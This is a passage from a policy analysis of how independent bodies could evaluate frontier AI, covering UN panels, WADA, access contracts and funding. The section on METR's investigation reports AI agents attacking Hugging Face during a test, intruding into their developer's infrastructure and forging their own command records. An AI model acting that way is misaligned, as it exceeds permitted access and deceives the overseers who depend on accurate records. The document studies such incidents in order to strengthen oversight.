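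The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988, also assesses published research instead of producing its own. Governments have a larger role in the IPCC, reviewing drafts and approving the summary for policymakers. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the IPCC with the UN's new AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He recalls that developing countries wanted some link between governments and the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

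Governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved, but an AI report that took six years would describe obsolete systems. Oweke also doubts that the AI panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Neither panel can accredit an evaluation body or give it access to a developer's offices, but the AI panel needs evidence from such bodies. Its preliminary report in July warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). An evaluator that publishes early can reach every UN member through the panel's reports.

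### Networks of national authorities

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. They formed it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it about a year later. The UK now coordinates the network's work on shared methods, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

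The network has no powers over developers, so each member has only the access that its own law or its agreements with developers provide. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, for example, while AISI has to ask for it, and either may have promised the developer not to share what it learns. Britain and the United States both belonged to the network in September 2026, but membership gave AISI no right to the new models that the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold.

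Banking supervisors have achieved more with a similarly informal arrangement. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1974, agrees standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its charter gives its decisions no legal force, but dozens of countries have written the standards into law, partly because the committee's members are central banks and regulators that can make rules at home. The members also publish reviews of one another's rules. But each member has a reason to wait for its rivals to act first. The EU has postponed new rules on banks' trading risks at least twice, citing delays in the United States.

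The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, also puts pressure on non-members. Its members and regional groups examine each country's laws and enforcement, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere treat payments from those countries as riskier, which gives even reluctant governments a reason to reform. But no G7 country has been on the lists, so nobody knows how well this pressure would work against the largest Western economies.

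AI institutes could borrow from both. They could review one another's methods and agree to accept tests by any evaluator that a member country has approved. Developers would then face fewer repeated tests. Copying FATF's lists would be harder, because many of the network's members cannot impose rules on developers, and the United States, the country they would most need to influence, is itself a member.

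### Foundations, associations and host states

States can also recognise a body that exists only under private law. Such bodies are often set up in Switzerland, which offers two main forms. A foundation, such as the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), is a fund that its founder dedicates to a purpose, and it has no members or owners. An association has members, who can change its rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks in the global financial system, is an association.

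The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 without giving it legal personality. In 2013 it became a Swiss association, which let it make contracts in its own name. Its members are still finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its charter creates no legal duties for them. The AI institutes could turn their network into an association in the same way if it needed to hire staff or hold money.

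A private body remains subject to the law of the country where it registers. Swiss authorities must formally approve the statutes of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), according to LawInSport's *WADA Foundation Board approves changes to Statutes and Governance Regulations*. To limit such influence, a body can negotiate a host-state agreement with the government of the country where it is based. A modest agreement covers taxes and work permits for foreign staff. A stronger one grants immunity from lawsuits and bars the police from entering the premises without permission. In 2004 Switzerland granted immunities to the Global Fund, a Swiss foundation that pays for the prevention and treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Those immunities apply only in Switzerland, so the United States granted its own in 2006.

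An evaluation body that held secrets from American, European and Chinese developers would have good reason to want legal immunity in its host country, whose courts or police could otherwise demand those secrets. But immunity could also prevent a developer from suing over a leak, which might make developers less willing to share their secrets. The body could solve this by agreeing to binding arbitration in its contracts with developers. Immunity doesn't give evaluators access to anything, even in the host country.

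### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Governments can agree on a political declaration faster than on any of these arrangements, and in 2026 they published two on advanced AI within seven weeks. Finland and Norway led the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names representing 20 states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Other countries could still join, and the number has since risen to nearly 30. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing and questioned whether global rules could work without them.

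The leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. Companies cannot impose requirements on their competitors, so making these measures mandatory needs legislation, which the leaders do not promise.

They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The text leaves open who would set the thresholds, who would verify and whether any developer would have to admit the verifiers.

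The second declaration, set out in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), came from a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. Companies as well as countries signed this one. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

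Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies as signatories. Her list leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. She reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussions.

The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, backed by independent third-party evaluation. The developers make a weaker commitment to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives one favoured evaluator a few days with each model could plausibly claim to comply without changing anything.

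The Paris Call's signatories expect existing networks, including the international network of AI institutes, to help make evaluation results comparable, and they don't propose a new institution. They agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would be useful. Their most practical promise is to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

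CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, and it has no penalty for a company that breaks its word. CeSIA is right about enforcement, but an evaluation body can still use the text, as it can the White House Accord, to press a company for access. It can also ask each signatory government to write third-party evaluation into law or its purchasing rules.

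The table compares what the four routes provide.

| Route | Legal personality | Immunities | Access to developers | Duties on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution (UN panel) | Part of the UN | Probably those of UN experts, under an older treaty | None | The UN Secretariat must support it; developers have no duties |
| Network of authorities | Usually none | None of its own | Whatever each member has at home | None until members change national law |
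| Foundation or association | Yes, under national law | Only through an agreement with each state that grants them | Through contracts | Only on those who sign contracts |
| Political declaration | None, because it creates no body | None | At most a qualified promise | Political and moral only |

### How anti-doping gained its authority

WADA combined most of these routes over several years. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), itself an association under Swiss law, founded the agency in November 1999 with five million Swiss francs. According to WADA's *Constitutive Instrument of Foundation* (1999), the agency's task was to obtain a "moral and political commitment" from governments and sports bodies to follow its recommendations, but it could not order them to. The founders foresaw that it might need a stronger basis and allowed it to plan a conversion into a body under public international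 law.

#### Contracts and a declaration

WADA's authority over athletes came through contracts. In March 2003 it adopted the World Anti-Doping Code, a common set of rules on banned substances, testing and penalties. The IOC made the Code compulsory for the Olympic movement, and international sports federations wrote it into their own rules. Athletes accept those rules, including testing without notice and appeals to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, when they join a federation or enter a competition. A sprinter who refuses a test can therefore lose her place at the Olympics even if her country has no law on doping.

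Governments gave their support separately through the *Copenhagen Declaration on Anti-Doping in Sport*, a "political and moral understanding" to recognise WADA, support the Code and work towards a convention. Fifty governments signed immediately and 23 more said they would, according to *Governments, Sports Federations Endorse Anti-Doping Code*, an announcement on the website of AFVD, Germany's American football association. Sportcal reported that the total later reached 181.

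The declaration had no more legal force than the Paris Call, but governments had a reason to act on it. Croatia's foreign ministry explained in 2003 that athletes from countries that did not adopt the standards would be unable to compete internationally.

#### The UNESCO convention

A sports federation cannot use contracts to search a laboratory or stop a shipment of steroids at the border. Governments can do both, but the Code, as a non-governmental document, could not legally bind them, as Sportcal points out. So in October 2005 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a convention against doping in sport. It commits states to measures in line with the Code's principles and gives WADA an advisory role, according to UN News' *New UN-backed convention against doping in sport adopted unanimously*.

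When WADA updates its list of banned substances, the new list takes effect under the convention unless two-thirds of the member states object. A convention on AI could treat a list of required tests the same way, so governments would not have to renegotiate it whenever models changed.

#### Penalties and unpaid dues

Even with a convention, WADA depends on sports bodies to use their powers. In July 2016 it recommended barring Russian athletes from the Rio Olympics because of state-run doping, but the IOC left most decisions to individual federations. Later that year WADA's board gave the agency authority to develop graded penalties for organisations that break the Code. WADA's *Foundation Board equips Agency to be fit for the future* describes this as making the agency an international regulator.

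It has had less success in making governments pay. Under WADA's founding deed, if either governments or the Olympic movement pays less than the other, that side gets at least one fewer board seat. This puts pressure on governments as a group but does little to make any one of them pay. The United States has withheld $11.4 million in dues since 2023, according to *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026). That is about a fifth of WADA's 2027 budget, which the agency approved even though Russia also had unpaid dues, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). WADA's risk committee considers finances the agency's biggest risk. A Russian news report, m24.ru's *WADA выразило обеспокоенность из-за неуплаты взносов Россией и США*, adds that WADA has already planned cuts to its research grants for 2026.

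The United States' dispute with WADA arose from WADA's handling of doping cases involving Russia and Chinese swimmers. In June 2026 WADA did not invite the United States to a meeting about reforms, including a proposal to move some testing at major events from the host country's agency to an independent one. A spokesman said the reason was the unpaid dues, according to the Associated Press' *US drug czar blasts WADA* (2026). Sara Carter, the White House drug policy official, called the exclusion unjustifiable. A government can withhold money to demand better oversight or to punish findings it dislikes, and outsiders may struggle to tell which.

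American athletes must still follow the Code because sports bodies, not the US government, impose their obligations. This is a strong argument for basing an evaluation body's authority on contracts, which can survive a dispute with a major government. Contracts would offer less protection in AI, where a government that objected to the body could press developers in its country to stop cooperating.

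AI also has no equivalent of the Olympics, which competitors badly want to enter and one organisation controls. Cloud companies come closest, because many developers rent computing power from them, and a rental contract could require independent evaluation. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop AI or invest in other developers. Insurers and public buyers have fewer such conflicts. A developer could do without any one of them, but would find it harder to refuse a large group that used the same contract clause.

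### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a body that would include both developers and evaluators. It would coordinate their work with governments, set standards quickly, certify evaluators and advise regulators.

A developer that wanted to train a powerful model would first apply to the consortium, which would classify the planned system mainly by its computing power. Evaluators would test the most advanced systems repeatedly during training, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour that nobody had anticipated. They would test systems a generation behind just as strictly, but would already know which dangers to look for.

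The consortium could then assign evaluators according to their strengths, so that developers would not choose their own evaluators. Each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the system it evaluated. If an evaluator discovered a new dangerous capability, the consortium would alert other developers and evaluators and coordinate a response, possibly a pause by every developer with a similar system.

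Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest fixing the price of evaluations so that evaluators would cover every type of risk, including the less profitable ones. They also suggest limiting the number of certificates for each type, expecting evaluators to compete for them by improving their methods. They acknowledge that price fixing could conflict with American competition law. Limiting certificates could also protect established evaluators from newcomers, which would be unfortunate in such a small field. Members with a conflict of interest might have only a passive role, with no say in decisions or standards. One of the co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which could have joined as an evaluator.

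The consortium would need no treaty if governments separately required developers to use its certified evaluators. Two of the paper's precedents are less helpful on this point because they depend on treaties. The paper presents the International Civil Aviation Organization as the best example of an institution that includes both auditors and those they audit, and it uses nuclear inspections to show that outsiders can examine sensitive technology.

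A better precedent from the paper is the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, a private body that sets data security rules. Card companies impose those rules through contracts, so a shop that wants to accept cards has little choice but to follow them. The system works, as anti-doping does, because somebody controls access to something that the people under inspection want.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues planned to gather feedback, hold a workshop, raise money and then form the consortium. There is no public sign that they formed it. Parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere, though not necessarily because of the paper. The AI Evaluator Forum writes standards for evaluators, the Frontier Model Forum connects developers, the international network compares governments' methods, and California is preparing to designate evaluators.

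No organisation is known to assign evaluators to developers across borders or to have authority to coordinate a pause. Those functions would take the most control away from developers, which probably helps explain why they are missing. The paper warns that the consortium could become a lobby for its members or a standards body with no means of enforcement.

### Developers in states that stay out

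None of these routes can compel a developer to cooperate if its state does not take part. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model in a country that has joined no network and signed no declaration, uses the model only internally, and sells nothing abroad. The UN panel cannot demand the company's records, a Swiss foundation has no contract with it, and foreign regulators have no sales to restrict. Evaluators might not learn that the model exists.

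Foreign governments and evaluators have more options if the company depends on other countries. If it sells the model in the EU, the AI Office can demand access and fine the company for refusing. If it rents computers or buys chips abroad, its suppliers' governments can attach conditions. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let others run the model, anyone with enough computing power can test it without permission. Evaluators can already do this with many Chinese models, but testing a model reveals little about how the company monitors its systems or decides what to release.

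Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast this problem with the certification of organic food. A country can keep falsely labelled food out of its shops even if its neighbour does not, but it cannot protect itself as easily from a dangerous AI system abroad, because an agent that escapes from its developer can attack computers anywhere.

States can refuse to join a treaty too, so a treaty would not remove this gap. But if Britain and the United States had both joined one, the US government could have had a legal duty not to obstruct British testers in September 2026.

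A new body can start without a treaty by signing contracts with willing developers and asking the governments of one or two large markets to require evaluation by law. A host-state agreement becomes worth the effort once the body holds secrets from developers in several countries.

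## Agreeing access with AI developers

Few evaluators can yet rely on a law to gain access to AI developers. Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, and the EU's AI Office decides case by case whether to demand access. Other evaluators need a contract with the developer, and in practice that contract determines what they can investigate. A body set up to investigate sabotage by AI models cannot do so if its contract only lets it prompt a finished product for a few days.

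### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program and retrieve hidden data. On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. It agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research would answer seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions closely matched ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour, and chose the dates the investigation would cover.

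METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. The team began with about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It asked for more and received about 200, but the full record of the agents' message board arrived only late on the last day. In its first draft, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it proposed a wider search for data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing material, because reconstructing the rest would take much longer, and invited the team back for two more days.

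During that second visit the team checked how much it was missing. It picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then offered a third visit and another 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

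The extra data changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had forged parts of their own records, by making a command appear to return a result it never produced. It found forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. A report based on the original two days would not have included the forgeries, and METR got the fuller data only because OpenAI chose to invite it back.

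METR could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems itself. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. As a result, the report explains in detail what the agents did but not how training produced agents that would do it, a question METR had included in its July proposal. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

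OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of its work, but could remove any other non-public information from the report. For example, it allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

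METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledges that it knew a report like this might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report's detail makes them fairly credible, but readers cannot tell how a team without that worry would have written the report.

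### The September pledges and what followed

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. NPR reports that he promised "employee level" access. That phrase is imprecise because employees' access varies. Most can read the company's internal chat, but only some can run an unreleased model without safeguards, and perhaps very few can copy its weights.

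Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which gives a more exact standard. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. The letter sets four more conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them or pays them according to their findings. (Accenture's wider business with Anthropic could fail this test.)
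- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak promptly to the company's board.
- Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.

Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from these terms, though others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, work at universities.

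A year earlier, developers had described outside assessment quite differently. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report treats it as a complement to a company's internal work. Developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and they decide when that is. More usefully, the report explains what different jobs require. Someone repeating a developer's test needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. Someone reviewing the test's design can work mainly from documents, and someone reviewing the whole safety argument also needs to know what level of risk the company accepts and why.

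Apollo Research doubts that tests of a finished model can rule out scheming, so it proposes "training-run assessments". It would examine checkpoints from different stages of training, the tasks and rewards the developer used, and how the company responded to warning signs. A senior employee might not have all of this readily available, so "employee level" access could still be insufficient for these assessments.

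OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, sets out its own protocols for scope, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. These resources include source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four organisations' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

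No binding standard exists, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the pilot may well satisfy the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the accord contains a promise of an outside assessment, whereas Altman promised a level of access.

All four organisations accept that evaluators need confidential information and that some secrets need protection, but they disagree about who decides what is relevant. The AI Evaluator Forum would settle this in advance by tying access to a senior role. Apollo would do so by listing the evidence it needs to answer its question. OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum leave more of the decision to the developer.

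### Terms of an access agreement

#### Models and versions

Evaluators commonly distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send it prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's unedited reasoning, or a version of the model without safeguards. White-box access lets them study the weights and the activity inside the model, or train it further. Kalkar and colleagues cite 2026 research by Charnock and colleagues on how developers limit evaluators' access to details of their models.

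Higher levels of access make dangerous abilities easier to detect, but they also expose more of a company's most valuable secrets to evaluators. Anyone who steals the weights has the whole model, and a competitor could use the model's reasoning to learn how the company trained it. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting evaluators run their analyses there.

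The contract should specify exactly which model versions evaluators can access, including one without safeguards, and require the developer to disclose any differences from the released version. It should also cover access after incidents. OpenAI had good reason to lock away the model that attacked Hugging Face, but a company could keep such a model isolated and still let investigators question it under supervision.

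#### Internal records

An evaluator who sees only what the developer selects is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote from another study. But a company cannot reasonably open every file to evaluators, because its logs contain customers' private conversations and some of its records are irrelevant to the evaluation.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a written plan before testing starts, in which the evaluator names the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. The evaluator would record and justify any later changes. The plan should also give evaluators the right to check whether the records are complete. METR's random sample of messages is a good model because it required little data and revealed a large gap. If customer data is relevant, the developer can remove names before sharing it, and the evaluator can inspect a few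 originals on site to confirm that nothing else was removed.

#### Time

Kalkar and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Stosz and colleagues on "razor-thin" deadlines that make it hard to draw confident conclusions. SecureBio's four days with Astra and METR's first two days at OpenAI are recent examples. Developers worry that a long evaluation will delay their release while a competitor's goes ahead.

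They can avoid much of that delay by admitting evaluators during training, when there is still time to fix a problem. For the final version, the contract could adopt AEF-1's minimum of 20 business days. This period should start only when everything in the plan works, and pause whenever access fails. Otherwise a developer could use up the evaluator's time with a broken login. In an emergency, the evaluator could publish a short first report, provided it has a right to return and finish the evaluation.

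#### Computing resources

METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days at OpenAI. Its analysts depended on AI agents because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI initially limited METR to 40 million tokens a minute, but raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit. OpenAI's safety filters obstructed the work until the company provided a version without the cyberattack filters.

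A developer needs to control costs and keep capacity for its own staff. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree on a quota, a speed and any exemptions from filters before the evaluation starts.

The choice of model to analyse the transcripts also matters. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. OpenAI would understandably refuse to send its transcripts to a rival's servers, but an evaluator could run another company's open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines and compare the results.

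#### Confidentiality and security checks

Evaluators can be a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A developer can fairly ask evaluators for background checks, secure equipment and limits on copying. Some evaluators already limit access themselves, including Apollo Research, which shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

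If the developer runs the security checks on evaluators, it can reject one it dislikes and cite security as the reason. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the authority that designates evaluators, or a third party it hires, run the checks instead. Until such an authority exists, the developer and the evaluator can choose a security firm together and agree on the criteria.

The duty of confidentiality should have exceptions that let evaluators disclose the terms of their access, what the developer refused to show them, and any serious danger they report to the authorities. Evaluators also need secure control of their own notes. After METR's first visit, OpenAI held the team's unfinished draft and sent it the next morning. A company under more pressure might have taken longer, so both sides should have a copy of the notes that neither can delete.

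#### Editorial control

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of four companies and let them approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies fear that a detailed report could help attackers or competitors. But if they can remove anything non-public, they can also remove the most damaging evidence and leave the conclusion looking poorly supported.

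The AI Evaluator Forum would limit redactions to intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would set a time limit on the process. A contract could give the developer ten working days to request redactions on those grounds, after which the evaluator may publish. The evaluator should mark each redaction and say whether it affects a conclusion, and nobody should be able to redact the conclusions.

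#### Termination

A developer must be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets, but a general right to cancel the contract would also let it remove one who has just found something embarrassing. The contract should therefore list the serious breaches that justify termination and require written reasons. If one evaluator is accused of a breach, the developer could suspend that person's access immediately while a neutral party examines the accusation, and the rest of the team would continue working.

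If the agreement ends early, the evaluator should still be able to publish what it has found and say who ended the work. A developer can also retaliate less visibly by letting a short contract expire. The evaluator can't force a renewal, but it can ask for a public explanation if the developer declines to renew while questions are still open.

### Contact with staff

Engineers can tell evaluators things that a company's records may leave out, such as which alerts everyone ignores or a test that never appeared in a report. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during its investigation, and their explanations helped it understand how OpenAI had assembled the data.

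#### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him orally it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

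Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak. KJZZ reports that he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang did not give a specific reason for her own dismissal, but warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside groups could also be dismissed.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it remained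 committed to embedding outside assessors. Five weeks later it named the first four organisations, including METR, so Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The effect on other staff may be similar either way. If employees do not know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, careful people will say as little as possible.

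#### Protected contact

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that the monitoring system has skipped some training runs, and wants to tell Apollo. According to NPR, if she is not on the list of pre-approved employees, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But that helps only if the assessors already know whom to ask for, and the engineer's managers would learn that she had come forward.

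The company's worry about leaks is reasonable too. An employee could give away a valuable training method in a casual chat, and the evaluator might work with a competitor the following month.

An agreement could meet both needs by letting any employee book a private conversation with the evaluator in the secure environment, where the evaluator's confidentiality duties apply. The agreement would specify in writing which subjects are off limits, such as customers' data, and authorise employees to discuss anything else relevant to the evaluation. This protection would not cover an employee who sent the same information to an evaluator's private phone. The evaluator would keep employees' names confidential and look for records that confirm what they said before publishing it.

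People who use the channel also need protection against retaliation. If OpenAI later tried to dismiss the engineer and she believed her conversation was the reason, she could ask for a review by someone outside management. OpenAI would have to give the reviewer its reasons and evidence in writing before the dismissal became final, though it could suspend her access to secrets in the meantime. Such a review might have settled whether Korbak and Balesni had broken a rule.

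Employees are not parties to the access agreement and may be unable to enforce it, so the developer should repeat the promise in its employment contracts. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to public officials or to colleagues with the authority to act, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators.

### Settling disputes over access

Even a careful contract will leave arguments about which information is "relevant". Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitration authority whose decisions would be final and legally binding. An evaluator that needed more information would record its request, the reason and the effect on the assessment. A company that objected would have to offer an alternative. If they could not agree, the authority would either order the company to hand over the information or accept the alternative.

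One model is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate to their project. A national regulator then sends the request to the company, which has 15 days to ask for a change. The company can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information, but it must propose another way to meet the researchers' need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

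This procedure prevents a flat refusal, because a company has to say what it would provide instead. But it would be too slow for many AI evaluations. Thirty days is longer than the 20 business days AEF-1 recommends for the whole evaluation, and a developer could release the model before anyone had ruled. The European regulator also has statutory power to punish a platform that ignores its decision, and nobody has yet set up an equivalent authority for AI evaluators.

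In their contract, the evaluator and the developer can name an arbitrator to settle disputes over access. The arbitrator should have technical knowledge and no ties to either side, and the contract can require a decision within five working days. The evaluation period would pause until the decision. If the developer still refused access, the evaluator would report that it had too little evidence for a finding. Arbitration also works well across borders because more than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Their courts generally enforce arbitrators' awards from other member states, so a British evaluator could ask an American court to enforce an award against a developer in California.

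The arbitrator can apply only the terms the parties agreed. If the contract excludes the company's own infrastructure, as METR's did, the arbitrator cannot add it.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also test a public model without asking its developer. Their only agreement with the company is usually its terms of use, which may forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The company could close their accounts or sue them. American computer-crime law is another risk, although the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

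Safe harbours would reduce these risks by protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and from having the company close their accounts (a technical one). Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that many speakers supported both at an October 2024 workshop, which it organised with researchers from Stanford, MIT and the evaluation company Humane Intelligence.

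The protection needs conditions, because an attacker could also claim to be a researcher. Software companies usually ask people who find a flaw to avoid other users' data and to report privately before they publish. At the workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI had no settled rules of this kind. For example, if a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, a researcher may not know whom to tell. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated reporting of AI flaws, with a process for deciding disputed cases.

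A company's promise protects researchers only from that company, so if a test leads an AI agent to break into somebody else's computer, the computer's owner can still sue. Uninvited researchers also cannot examine unreleased models and internal logs or interview staff. But because the developer does not approve their drafts and has no invitation to withdraw, they can publish findings that an embedded evaluator might hesitate to publish.

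## Funding the body without giving the payer control

An evaluator whose income depends on the company it is assessing is not independent, even if it has good access. An evaluation body has five main possible sources of money: a fee from a company that chose it, a pooled fund that several companies pay into voluntarily, a compulsory levy, a government budget, or donations. The best evidence on how payment affects findings comes from two older fields, pollution control and bond rating.

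### The Gujarat pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system with the regulator's help and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

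The original scheme had the kinds of safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

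The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
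- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

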